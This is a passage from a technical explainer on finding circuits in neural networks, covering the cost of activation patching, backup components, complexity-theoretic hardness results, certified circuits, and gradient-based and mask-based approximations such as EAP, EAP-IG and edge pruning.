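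Setting a neuron to zero can therefore put it in a state that it never reaches on real text, and every later component then receives values that never occurred in training. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt cause such abnormal behaviour in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Swapping in an activation from another prompt keeps each activation realistic, but the combination may still be one that no prompt produces. For example, one head may carry information about the Louvre while all the others carry information about the Colosseum. Testing the hospital's model on a heavy smoker with unstained fingers has the same problem.

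### Counting the runs

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, which process each token's list of numbers separately. Testing each of these 156 components once on each of 100 pairs of prompts takes 15,600 runs. There are far more connections than components, because every component takes input from all the earlier ones and each head has three separate inputs. Including connections from the prompt and to the output, there are 32,491, and testing each one on 100 pairs takes about 3.2 million runs.

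ACDC needs fewer tests because it skips components that no longer have a path to the output. Khadka ran it on ten behaviours of GPT-2 small, with 20 prompt pairs for each, and counted between 3,401 and 19,940 forward passes per behaviour. The smallest circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.9 had between 67 and 502 connections. For naming a country's capital, none of the three thresholds he tried produced a circuit that reached 0.9, and the best circuit scored 0.72.

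Learned features make the numbers much larger. A sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features at each of 12 layers gives 393,216 features, and two adjacent layers have 32,768², or about 1.07 billion, possible connections between features. The following table assumes a computer that completes 1,000 runs per second.

| What the researcher tests | Tests per prompt pair | Runs for 100 pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
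| Heads and MLP blocks | 156 | 15,600 | 16 seconds |
| Connections between them | 32,491 | 3.2 million | 54 minutes |
| All learned features | 393,216 | 39 million | 11 hours |
| Feature connections between two adjacent layers | 1.07 billion | 107 billion | 3.4 years |

These figures are for one behaviour of a very small model. A model with a thousand times as many parameters needs roughly a thousand times as much computation per run, and usually has more layers and larger dictionaries.

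Most of this work is unnecessary, because only a small fraction of learned features are active on any one prompt. If a feature is zero on both prompts of a pair, swapping its value changes nothing. If 500 features per layer are active on at least one of the two prompts, testing them takes 6,000 runs per pair instead of 393,216. Testing their connections between two adjacent layers takes 250,000 runs per pair instead of 1.07 billion. For 100 pairs, testing the connections takes about seven hours instead of 3.4 years.

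For single features, this shortcut is exact when the feature's value is replaced with zero or swapped for its value on the other prompt. It does not work when the replacement is an average, because a feature that is only sometimes active has an average above zero, so the replacement would switch it on. For connections, the shortcut is only approximate, because a feature that is inactive on both prompts may become active when the two are artificially mixed.

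Researchers can also use fewer runs by testing large units first. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching everything at one layer and word position, and moving on to heads or neurons only where this has an effect. Like the halving search for influential words, this can overlook two components in the same group whose effects cancel. Attribution patching, an alternative that needs less computation, uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once.

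### Components that can replace one another

If a later component needs a signal from only one of A and B, replacing either one alone changes nothing, as with the two words that could each make a film review positive. Testing every component individually would therefore make both A and B seem irrelevant.

Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer with this structure. ACDC cut the connection from one of the two heads because the other still worked, and then had to keep the remaining one. The resulting circuit reproduced the output perfectly but left out half of the mechanism.

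Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching in the opposite direction solves this problem. The researcher runs the prompt that lacks the behaviour and copies in one activation from the prompt that has it. Restoring either A or B alone now brings the behaviour back. But this reverse test fails when both signals are necessary. In their hypothetical circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head carries "Nobel" to the next word's position, where a neuron combines it with "Peace". If the prompt being patched consists of random words, restoring the head's output is not enough, because "Peace" is still missing.

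Running both kinds of test doubles the cost and still leaves gaps. If any two of three components are enough, neither test finds any of them:

| What the later component needs | Replacing one activation | Restoring one activation |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | breaks the behaviour | no change |
| Either A or B | no change | restores the behaviour |
| Any two of A, B and D | no change | no change |

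Testing components in pairs would solve these cases, but 10,000 components form 49,995,000 pairs. Testing each one on 100 prompt pairs would take about 5 billion runs, or 58 days at 1,000 runs per second. Triples would take more than 3,000 times as long, and finding a mechanism with four interchangeable components requires testing all four together.

Such redundancy occurs in real models. In the John and Mary task, three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

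*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same pattern in factual recall, where knocking out one attention layer made another increase its effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so a test would still detect the original layer but would measure less than a third of its importance. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured individual attention heads in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. Other components partly compensated for many of the heads in later layers.

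Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on single tests of the intact model can always find the backups. A backup that is completely inactive until another component fails can have exactly the same activation, gradient and removal effect as a component that does nothing. Their method therefore removes a known set of components first and measures how much each remaining component's effect grows:

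growth of u = (effect of removing u once the set is gone) − (effect of removing u from the intact model)

For the three name-writing heads, this method takes 284 evaluations, two for each of the 141 other heads plus two reference runs. Testing every pair of heads would take 10,296. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the backups. The method needs so few tests because the researcher already knows which set to remove, so it can complete a partly known circuit but cannot find one from scratch.

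Ahmad and colleagues question whether backups switch on at all. They argue that many of these components oppose the main signal all the time, in proportion to its strength. The contribution of such a component r at dose λ is

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r does not depend on the main component and γ_r is negative. Suppose the main component adds 3 to the logit difference and a counterweight takes away 1. Removing the main signal also removes the opposition, so the total falls by 2 instead of 3. The counterweight seems to have come to the rescue, although it has only stopped pushing back.

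Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true and false statements in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 internal directions downstream of the main components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at intermediate doses well. The proportion of counterweights may be unusual, because they chose directions linked to words for truth and falsehood. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test in the John and Mary circuit followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

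If they are right, single tests could show that many of these components push against the correct answer in the intact model. The tests would still miss any component whose own contribution cancels this opposing effect, so that own_r + γ_r = 0.

Some behaviours have no obvious backup circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models. After deleting each circuit, the researchers repeated the same gradient-based search on the remaining connections and found no compact replacement with faithfulness much above zero. They note that a backup could still exist but be spread over many connections or require different prompts to find.

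## How hard is the search in principle, and what does scaling require?

Testing components one at a time misses those that can back each other up, and testing every combination takes too many runs. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, which form about 9 × 10⁴⁶ subsets. A cleverer search might skip nearly all of them, but computational complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no fast search can find the smallest circuits in every network.

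### What makes a problem hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, which takes a millisecond at a billion steps per second. Going through all 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of 100 components at the same speed would take about 40 trillion years.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The hardness results below all assume this or a similar conjecture.

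Some hard problems become manageable when a particular quantity k is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in f(k) × nᶜ steps, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant, and f can grow arbitrarily fast. For k = 10 and a million components, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × n steps needs about a billion steps, or about a second. Trying every set of ten components would require checking about 3 × 10⁵³ sets.

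A researcher might also accept an approximation, such as a circuit at most five neurons or 10 per cent larger than the smallest one. The algorithm itself might be allowed to be wrong in a few cases or to succeed only with high probability.

### Small circuits are hard to find

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examined whether any of these workarounds makes circuits easier to find. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which transformers contain as MLP blocks, so the results also apply to searches for individual neurons in language models.

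| What the researcher asks for | On known inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At most k neurons that reproduce the output by themselves | NP-complete | harder still |
| At most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons whose activations, copied from another input, produce that input's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A circuit of any size with one neuron known to be indispensable | polynomial time | open |
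| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | polynomial time | open |

The proof for the first row uses the NP-complete problem of deciding, from a list of who knows whom, whether there are k people who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues turn the list into a network with one input neuron, a neuron for each person and a neuron for each pair of acquaintances. A pair's neuron is active only if the neurons of both people are present. The output neuron is active only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are active, which is the number of pairs among k people.

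For k = 5, the output needs ten active pairs. A circuit of 17 neurons can provide them only if it consists of the input, the output, and the neurons for five people and the ten pairs among them. Such a circuit therefore exists exactly when five people all know one another, so a fast way to find small circuits would also solve the puzzle quickly.

This network has only two hidden layers, and all its non-zero weights are 1, so keeping networks shallow or their weights small doesn't make the problem tractable. Searching only for very small circuits doesn't make it tractable either, because the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable in circuit size. The same is true of finding sets whose removal changes the output. Searching for backups in pairs, then triples, then groups of four takes rapidly more computation, and no algorithm can avoid this growth in every network.

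The versions of the problem that require the smallest set cannot be approximated efficiently under any of the schemes that Adolfi and colleagues studied. No polynomial-time algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within whatever percentage of it we choose. This is still true if the algorithm is allowed occasional errors.

Finding a circuit is harder when it must be correct on all inputs. Checking a proposed circuit on one known input takes a single run, but directly checking it on every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs means covering 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version is among the hardest problems of the form "is there a circuit that works for every input?", a class that computer scientists believe is larger than NP. They suggest that this partly explains why some circuits look right on a test set and fail elsewhere.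 The proof shows that ruling out such failures takes more work, but a circuit can also fail because the test set was too narrow.

The same limits apply to input features. Suppose the hospital's model flags every patient whose estimated probability of lung disease is above 50 per cent. For a patient who coughs, the cough entry is sufficient for the flag, because the estimate is at least 67 per cent whatever the other entries contain. Finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs is NP-hard even for a network with a single hidden layer. The problem is not fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the set, and the probabilistic approximation schemes also fail.

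### What a fast search can find

To find neurons that respond to a concept, a researcher only needs to run the model once per example and record every neuron's activation. The problem stays tractable if silencing the neuron must also change the model's behaviour, because this adds only one test per neuron. But testing neurons one at a time cannot show which ones work together.

A more useful target is a quasi-minimal circuit. It reproduces the model's output and contains at least one component known to be indispensable to it, but its other components may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues find one by halving a list:

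1. Put the components in any order. The network must give the original output when no component is missing and a different output when all of them are.
2. Remove the first half of the list and run the network.
3. If the output is unchanged, extend the removal halfway into the rest of the list. If it has changed, restore the second half of what was removed.
4. Keep halving the uncertain range until removing the first m components preserves the output and removing the first m + 1 changes it.

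The circuit consists of everything after the first m components, and component m + 1 is indispensable to it. Each test halves the range of possible values for m. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, searching a million components takes 20 tests. Even if the output changes back and forth several times along the list, the search always ends at one of the changes.

The proof by Adolfi and colleagues takes for granted the condition in the first step, that a network with everything removed gives a different output. But a yes-or-no classifier with everything removed still gives one of its two answers, and that answer may happen to be right. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) make the condition an explicit requirement when they restate the algorithm in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*.

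A quasi-minimal circuit can be too large to be a useful explanation. Suppose a behaviour needs ten particular components out of a million, listed in random order. The search stops at the first of the ten, on average at about position 91,000. The circuit then contains about 909,000 components, only one of which the researcher knows to matter. If the ten were at the end of the list, the search would return only those ten. The quality of the result therefore depends on a guess about which components are important, which could come from gradients.

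The component at the boundary is indispensable to the circuit but not necessarily to the full model. When two components can replace each other, the search removes whichever comes first in the list and then finds the other indispensable, and ACDC does the same.

The researcher can shrink the circuit by repeating the search, each time keeping the indispensable component, discarding everything before it and halving the rest of the list again. Finding ten necessary components this way takes about 200 tests. If adding components never breaks a working circuit, every component in the final circuit is needed, but a smaller one may still exist. In the network of acquaintances, this search could return ten pairs involving 20 different people, which makes a circuit of 32 neurons instead of 17.

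Researchers can also check a small group of components for redundancy by removing every combination of them. In the John and Mary task, the three name-writing heads and their eight backups would take 2¹¹ = 2,048 runs per prompt. The number of runs depends on the size of the group rather than the model, but someone has to identify the group beforehand.

### What the hardness results mean for trained networks

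These results imply that, if the conjectures are right, every current or future polynomial-time search for small circuits must either fail on some networks or rely on assumptions about their structure.

The proofs use networks built by hand to encode puzzles, and training may never produce anything similar, so the results do not show that trained networks are among the hard cases. Some large instances of NP-complete problems can also be solved in practice. For example, programs for the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, often handle large formulas well. Adolfi and colleagues note that circuit problems on known inputs can in principle be translated into such formulas, although they did not test this on trained models.

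They think trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but that the evidence so far is against it. Existing methods often return circuits that are incomplete, contain superfluous parts or vary with the settings. They think ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones.

That explanation fits the failures, but so do others. ACDC also misses components because of the replacement values it uses and because backup components hide the effects of single removals. Both problems can occur in networks where an exhaustive search would take little compute, so poor results from ACDC are weak evidence that trained networks are hard to search in the sense used in the proofs.

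When a network is redundant, with many circuits for the same behaviour, finding a circuit is easier, but each is only one of several possible explanations. Counting the circuits would show how serious this problem is, but that is also intractable.

### When is a circuit minimal?

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality. They show why the difference matters with a tiny network that adds up three components:

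output = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For x between 0 and 1, the network outputs x. Removing the first or third component changes the output to 0, and removing the second changes it to 2x. Because each of these outputs is wrong, testing one component at a time would suggest that all three are indispensable. But removing the second and third together, or the first and second together, leaves the correct output, x.

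The following table gives the number of circuits a search has to evaluate for each grade. Each evaluation can take many model runs, for example one per prompt.

| Guarantee | 156 components | 1 million components |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal: at least one component is indispensable | 8 | 20 |
| Locally minimal: removing any one component breaks the circuit | up to about 12,000 | up to about 5 × 10¹¹ |
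| Subset-minimal: removing any group of components breaks it | 156, if adding components never breaks a working circuit | 1 million, under the same condition |
| Cardinally minimal: no working circuit has fewer components | exponential in the worst case | exponential in the worst case |

The condition in the third row is called monotonicity. The tiny network violates it because the third component works alone but fails once the first is added. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if a circuit has to work across whole ranges of inputs and replacement values, and if any mixture of activations from different inputs could also arise from a single input. The second assumption is strong, because patching can produce mixtures that no prompt would.

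### Circuits with proven guarantees

Testing a circuit on sample inputs leaves open what happens between the samples. Hadad and colleagues close this gap with neural network verification, which uses mathematical bounds on each layer to prove statements about a continuous range of inputs. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then has to prove that

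|f_circuit(z) − f_model(z)| ≤ δ

for every input z within a distance ε of the chosen images. Here f is the logit of the correct class and δ is the permitted difference.

They can also certify that the circuit tolerates different replacement values. The circuit runs on a fixed image, while the components outside it take the activations the full network would have on any image in the permitted range. This covers infinitely many replacement values rather than just zero or an average.

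Their search removes one component at a time and keeps it out only if the required property still holds. They ran it on image networks, with 100 or more batches of three images each, and compared it with the same search using ordinary tests on the sample images:

| Network's task | Components | Average circuit size, ordinary and certified | Ordinary circuits that also hold between the samples | Time per certified circuit |
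|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 and 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Recognising digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 and 15.8 | 19% | 10 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 and 29.6 | 28% | 17 minutes |
| Recognising objects | 72 filters | 16.5 and 19.2 | 47% | 50 minutes |

The ordinary searches took less than a second, but the circuits they found usually failed under tiny changes to the image. Certified circuits had only a few more components and provably withstood those changes. This is good evidence that agreement on a few samples is a poor guide to agreement on nearby inputs, at least when a search uses three images per circuit.

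Circuits are harder to certify over larger ranges of inputs. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes to the digit images that were five times as large, the average certified circuit kept 29 of the 31 neurons and took 28 minutes to find. Certifying a range of replacement values for the object network took 90 minutes and kept 66 of its 72 filters, about as many as ordinary tests with zeros kept. These circuits include more than nine tenths of their networks, so they are weak explanations, however reliable they are.

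They also looked for the smallest possible circuits in the digit network. A set of neurons is a blocking set if removing it breaks every circuit. Any working circuit must therefore contain at least one neuron from each blocking set, so the size of the smallest collection that does this is a lower limit on circuit size. In some runs, the one-at-a-time search found a circuit of exactly that size, which proves that no smaller circuit works. With 31 neurons, there are at most 4,991 possible blocking sets of up to three neurons to check, but a million components would have about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples.

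Certifying a circuit in the object network took about 41 seconds per filter. At that rate, certifying one among the 393,216 learned features in the previous section's example would take about six months. It would actually take much longer, because verification is itself NP-hard and each check gets harder as the network grows. Hadad and colleagues limited each check to 45 seconds of search, and between 1 and 5 per cent of the checks in the final comparison ran out of time. They acknowledge that current verification tools cannot handle state-of-the-art models, and that transformers remain a major challenge.

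### Requirements for a scalable method

A method for models with millions of components therefore has to meet six requirements:

1. The number of model runs does not grow with the number of components. Halving comes much closer to this than separate tests, but any search by yes-or-no tests needs at least 178 of them to single out ten components among a million. A method that needs only a fixed number of runs must obtain far more than one yes or no from each, such as an estimate for every component.

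2. Memory use stays well below the number of possible connections. With 32,768 features at each of 12 layers, storing one four-byte number for every pair of features in different layers takes about 280 gigabytes. If only 500 features per layer are active on a prompt, their connections take 66 megabytes.

3. The method has a known error rate. Among 393,216 features, even a 1 per cent rate of false selections would add about 3,900 irrelevant ones.

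4. Someone tests the effects of joint changes. Single removals can mislead in both directions, so at a minimum the researcher has to switch off everything outside the selected set at once. Inside the set, joint tests are affordable if it is small. Removing each of 100 components and each pair of them, on 100 prompts, takes about 505,000 runs.

5. The results are stable when the examples change. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers one way to guarantee this for any existing search. It repeats the search on random subsets of the data and certifies which decisions about components do not depend on the particular examples. The repetition multiplies the cost, so the underlying search has to be cheap.

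6. The output is small enough to read. The full model always reproduces its own behaviour, so accuracy alone is not enough. A person can study a few dozen components, perhaps a few hundred with good labels, but not 909,000.

There is a tradeoff between estimating the effects of all components with little compute and actually testing joint changes. A natural compromise is to use the estimates to make a shortlist and then intervene only on the components in it. This works if the shortlist contains nearly everything that matters, because later tests cannot recover a component that was left out.

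No method can meet these requirements and also guarantee the smallest circuit that exactly reproduces the model's output on every input. Researchers have to give up the guarantee of smallest size anyway, because it is infeasible even for a single known input. Subset-minimality is a more realistic goal where monotonicity holds. Without monotonicity, researchers can only report which removals they have tried.

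Methods that scale to large models also have to give up covering all inputs. Researchers can instead state which prompts, or which range of inputs around them, a result covers. In small networks, certification can cover every input within a range, but larger ranges require more computation.

Researchers relax the requirement that a circuit match the model's output exactly, mainly because removing even an unimportant component usually shifts a continuous output slightly, so a circuit with no permitted error would include almost the whole model. Whether allowing such errors also makes the search easier is an open question, because the approximation results of Adolfi and colleagues concern the circuit's size, not the accuracy of its output.

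## How well do gradients and learned masks replace separate interventions?

Gradients estimate the effects of all components at once with less computation than any other method. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an activation changes slightly, and one calculation gives the gradient for every activation in the network. The resulting shortlists of components are often good, but the estimates fail when the output does not respond in proportion to the change in activation. Researchers can instead train a mask that selects which connections to keep, which takes more computation but tests many changes together.

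### Attribution patching

Activation patching changes a component's activation from a_c(x) to its value on another prompt, a_c(x′). If the logit difference m responded along a straight line, its slope at the original value would be enough to predict the result:

effect of c ≈ (a_c(x) − a_c(x′)) · ∂m/∂a_c

This is attribution patching, a first-order estimate that ignores any curvature in the response. Suppose an attention head's activation is 2 on the Colosseum prompt and 0.5 on the Louvre prompt, and m rises by 2 for each unit of activation. The estimated effect is (2 − 0.5) × 2 = 3. Most activations are lists of numbers, so the estimate multiplies each entry's difference by its gradient and adds the products.

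The activations come from one forward pass on each prompt. The gradients come from a single backward pass, which starts at the output and computes each component's gradient from those of the components after it. Training a neural network uses the same procedure, so standard software already provides it.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the estimate to connections and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). Because a component v reads only the sum of earlier outputs, changing the contribution of one earlier component, u, affects v exactly as much as changing the whole sum by the same amount. One gradient therefore serves every connection that leads into v:

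score(u → v) = (z_u(x) − z_u(x′)) · ∂m/∂(input of v)

Here z_u is the output of u. The 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small lead into only 445 inputs, counting three for each attention head, so 445 gradients are enough. For 100 prompt pairs, EAP needs 200 forward and 100 backward passes. A backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, so at 1,000 forward passes per second, EAP takes about 0.4 seconds, compared with 54 minutes for separate interventions.

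EAP keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores. On two of three tasks, it matched the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did, even though its estimates can be inaccurate. When Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with exact interventions on the task of completing Python documentation, the relation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice the true effects. Running ACDC on the connections that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone.

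### When the gradient is flat

Suppose the output rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays flat. Moving the activation from 3 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no change. Moving it from 0 to 3 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at 0 is 1, so attribution patching predicts an increase of 3.

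Averaging the gradient along the path from 3 to 0 corrects the estimate. The gradient is zero for the first two thirds of the path and 1 for the last third, so the average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives the correct change of 1. In practice, one averages over a few sampled points, which is less accurate. With five equally spaced points at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, only the one at 0.6 has a nonzero gradient, so the estimate is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, which is too low but no longer makes the component look irrelevant.

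Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied this idea, known as integrated gradients, to connections. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the two prompts in K steps and averages the gradients:

score(u → v) = (z_u(x) − z_u(x′)) · (1/K) Σ ∂m/∂(input of v), evaluated at x′ + (k/K)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, K

EAP-IG does this blending in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. Five steps are usually enough, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much computation as EAP. Unlike EAP, it can also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full model's predictions as its output measure. EAP takes its gradient at the point where nothing has changed, where this divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is therefore also zero.

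Because EAP-IG blends whole prompts, all activations change together along the path, so its scores no longer estimate the effect of changing one component alone. This can be an advantage. Suppose two components, A and B, are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the other, and the output is A + B, capped at 1. Replacing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so exact patching and EAP both give each component a score of zero. With five evenly spaced blends, A and B are both 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in turn. The output's gradient with respect to each component is 1 at the first two blends and 0 at the other three, so EAP-IG gives each a score of 0.4.

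Hanna and colleagues compared the resulting circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured circuit faithfulness on the scale of the output measure rather than by divergence:

circuit faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(x′)] / [m(x) − m(x′)]

As before, faithfulness is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an empty circuit. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they reached 1,000 connections. EAP had ranked the essential connection from the input to the first MLP block too low, while EAP-IG ranked it highly. On a category-naming task, such as answering "gems" for diamonds, EAP-IG with the divergence measure was fully faithful at 2,000 connections, and EAP was about half as faithful. But on the John and Mary task with the logit difference, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

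EAP-IG's errors relative to exact patching were not consistently smaller than EAP's, but its scores correlated better with the exact ones and agreed with them more often on the top 50 connections. On the category task, its circuits even did better than those from exact patching. Interchangeable components could explain this, but Hanna and colleagues raise the less favorable possibility that EAP-IG left out components that work against the correct answer.

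In larger models, the circuits can be big. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 for distinguishing living from non-living things. Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74 per cent of its connections, while GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B needed between 7 and 13 per cent.

### Correcting the estimates

Later researchers kept the basic estimate and tried to remove its errors. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways attribution patching can overlook important components. First, the gradient at the original activation may not represent the range that the patch crosses, as in the flat example. Second, a component's effects can cancel. If it raises the output by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.9 through a later component, the gradient is only the small difference, and a modest error in either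 effect can hide the component. Their variant, AtP*, changes the calculation to address both problems. It estimated effects better than ordinary attribution patching, which beat all the other fast methods they tried. They also provide a way to bound the probability that important components remain undetected.

Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradients in attribution patching with coefficients from different rules for passing credit backwards through the network, but still needs only one backward pass. *RelP* (2025) compared the two methods on 100 John and Mary prompts in eight models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. RelP's estimates were closer to exact patching, mainly for the outputs of MLP blocks and for the residual stream, the running total that components read from.

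Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the approximation. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of m, the corrected estimate of the change in m is

gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For example, if m = a² and the activation moves from 3 to 0, m falls by 9. The gradient at 3 is 6, so the first-order estimate is a fall of 18. The second derivative is 2, so the correction adds ½ × 2 × 9 = 9, which gives the correct fall of 9. The correction does not help in the flat example, where the second derivative at 3 is also zero.

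Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error in gradient estimates to how the rest of the network responds to a change, and little to the component itself. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They argue that AtP* is incomplete because it uses only local information. Correcting estimates with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750 per cent, far worse than no correction.

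Their correction works much better on some tasks than on others. The table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column shows the error after dividing the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
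| GPT-2 small, John and Mary | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

In Pythia-410M, the change in activation was so large that a single correction overshot. On factual recall, even five steps removed little of the error.

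A good correction can prevent a component from being wrongly excluded by a cut-off. One head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated words ranks 7th by its true effect on the John and Mary task but 27th by attribution patching. The second-order correction raises it to 12th.

The drawback is that the correction differs for each component, so every component needs at least one extra backward pass. Measuring the same component exactly takes only one forward pass, which normally requires less computation. The method is therefore more useful for explaining the errors than for saving computing time.

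### Adding a few exact measurements

A later proposal involving both of the same researchers uses exact measurements instead. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that the errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. A small sample can therefore correct the components outside it. Their method, GUIDED-AP, works as follows:

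1. Estimate every component's effect by attribution patching.
2. Sort the components by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and draw a small sample from each.
3. Measure the sampled components exactly, and add the median of their errors to all the unmeasured estimates.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates.

Suppose the sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.90. The median is 0.03, so the estimate for every unmeasured component rises by 0.03. The average would be 0.21 because one component has an unusually large error.

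The sample used to calculate the shift has to represent ordinary components. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the shift from the components with the largest estimates, the error nearly doubled on two of three tasks in Gemma-2-9B.

One experiment compared GUIDED-AP, using 256 exact measurements per layer, with spending the same computing time on the largest estimates alone. GUIDED-AP's average error across individual MLP neurons was 17 to 26 per cent lower in Gemma-2-9B and 14 to 18 per cent lower in Qwen3-32B, where the measurements covered only 1 per cent of each layer's neurons. In Gemma-2-9B, GUIDED-AP also had lower errors than integrated gradients and the second-order corrections at the settings tested.

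But both strategies found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma-2-9B. The correction mostly improves the many small estimates, so it matters less to someone who only wants a shortlist. GUIDED-AP was 7.9 times faster at reaching an average error of 1 per cent on the John and Mary task, but on verb agreement, measuring just the 32 largest estimates was quicker.

Researchers who study many prompts can also learn each component's typical error from a few of them and correct for it on new ones. This reduced the error in average effects on factual recall by 75 to 79 per cent, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. For the John and Mary task in Qwen2.5-7B, however, it increased the error by 52 per cent. Where the correction helped, a study would need 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saved as much work as the initial measurements required.

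None of these corrections solves the problem of backup components, because they all estimate the effect of changing one component alone.

### Training a mask

Edge pruning looks for a whole circuit at once. It gives each connection a number α between 0 and 1, and each component v then reads a mixture of values from the two prompts:

input of v = Σ_u [α_uv z_u + (1 − α_uv) z′_u]

With α = 1 the connection is intact, and with α = 0 it carries the value from the other prompt. Gradient descent adjusts all the α's together to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes as many of them as possible to zero. This joint training accounts for how the connections interact. But if either of two components is enough on its own, the penalty tends to remove one of them, so the mask misses the backup, as ACDC does.

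The mask needs one parameter per connection because keeping or cutting each connection is a separate decision. That is 32,491 parameters for GPT-2 small and, by the same count, about 3.9 million for CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing computer code. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports a run on CodeLlama-13B that used 32 H100 graphics processors. A mask for the 1.07 billion possible connections between two layers of learned features would take about 17 gigabytes, including the gradient and two running averages usually stored for each parameter during training. The model itself would need additional memory, and the mask would cover only one behaviour.

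According to the paper, EAP is faster on small datasets, circuits in large models can still have hundreds of connections, and a circuit can match the model's output perfectly but still misrepresent how the model computes it.

Masks are also difficult to train, because the strength of the penalty determines the circuit's size and each new size requires another mask. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, remove the penalty. Their method, MAttr, learns a score s_i for each component. At every training step it picks a random number k of components to keep and sets

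α_i = σ(s_i + c),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and c is the value that makes the α's add up to k. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the α's are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. The order stays the same for every k, so a single training run ranks the components for circuits of every size. Training older kinds of mask separately for each size cost about 50 times as much.

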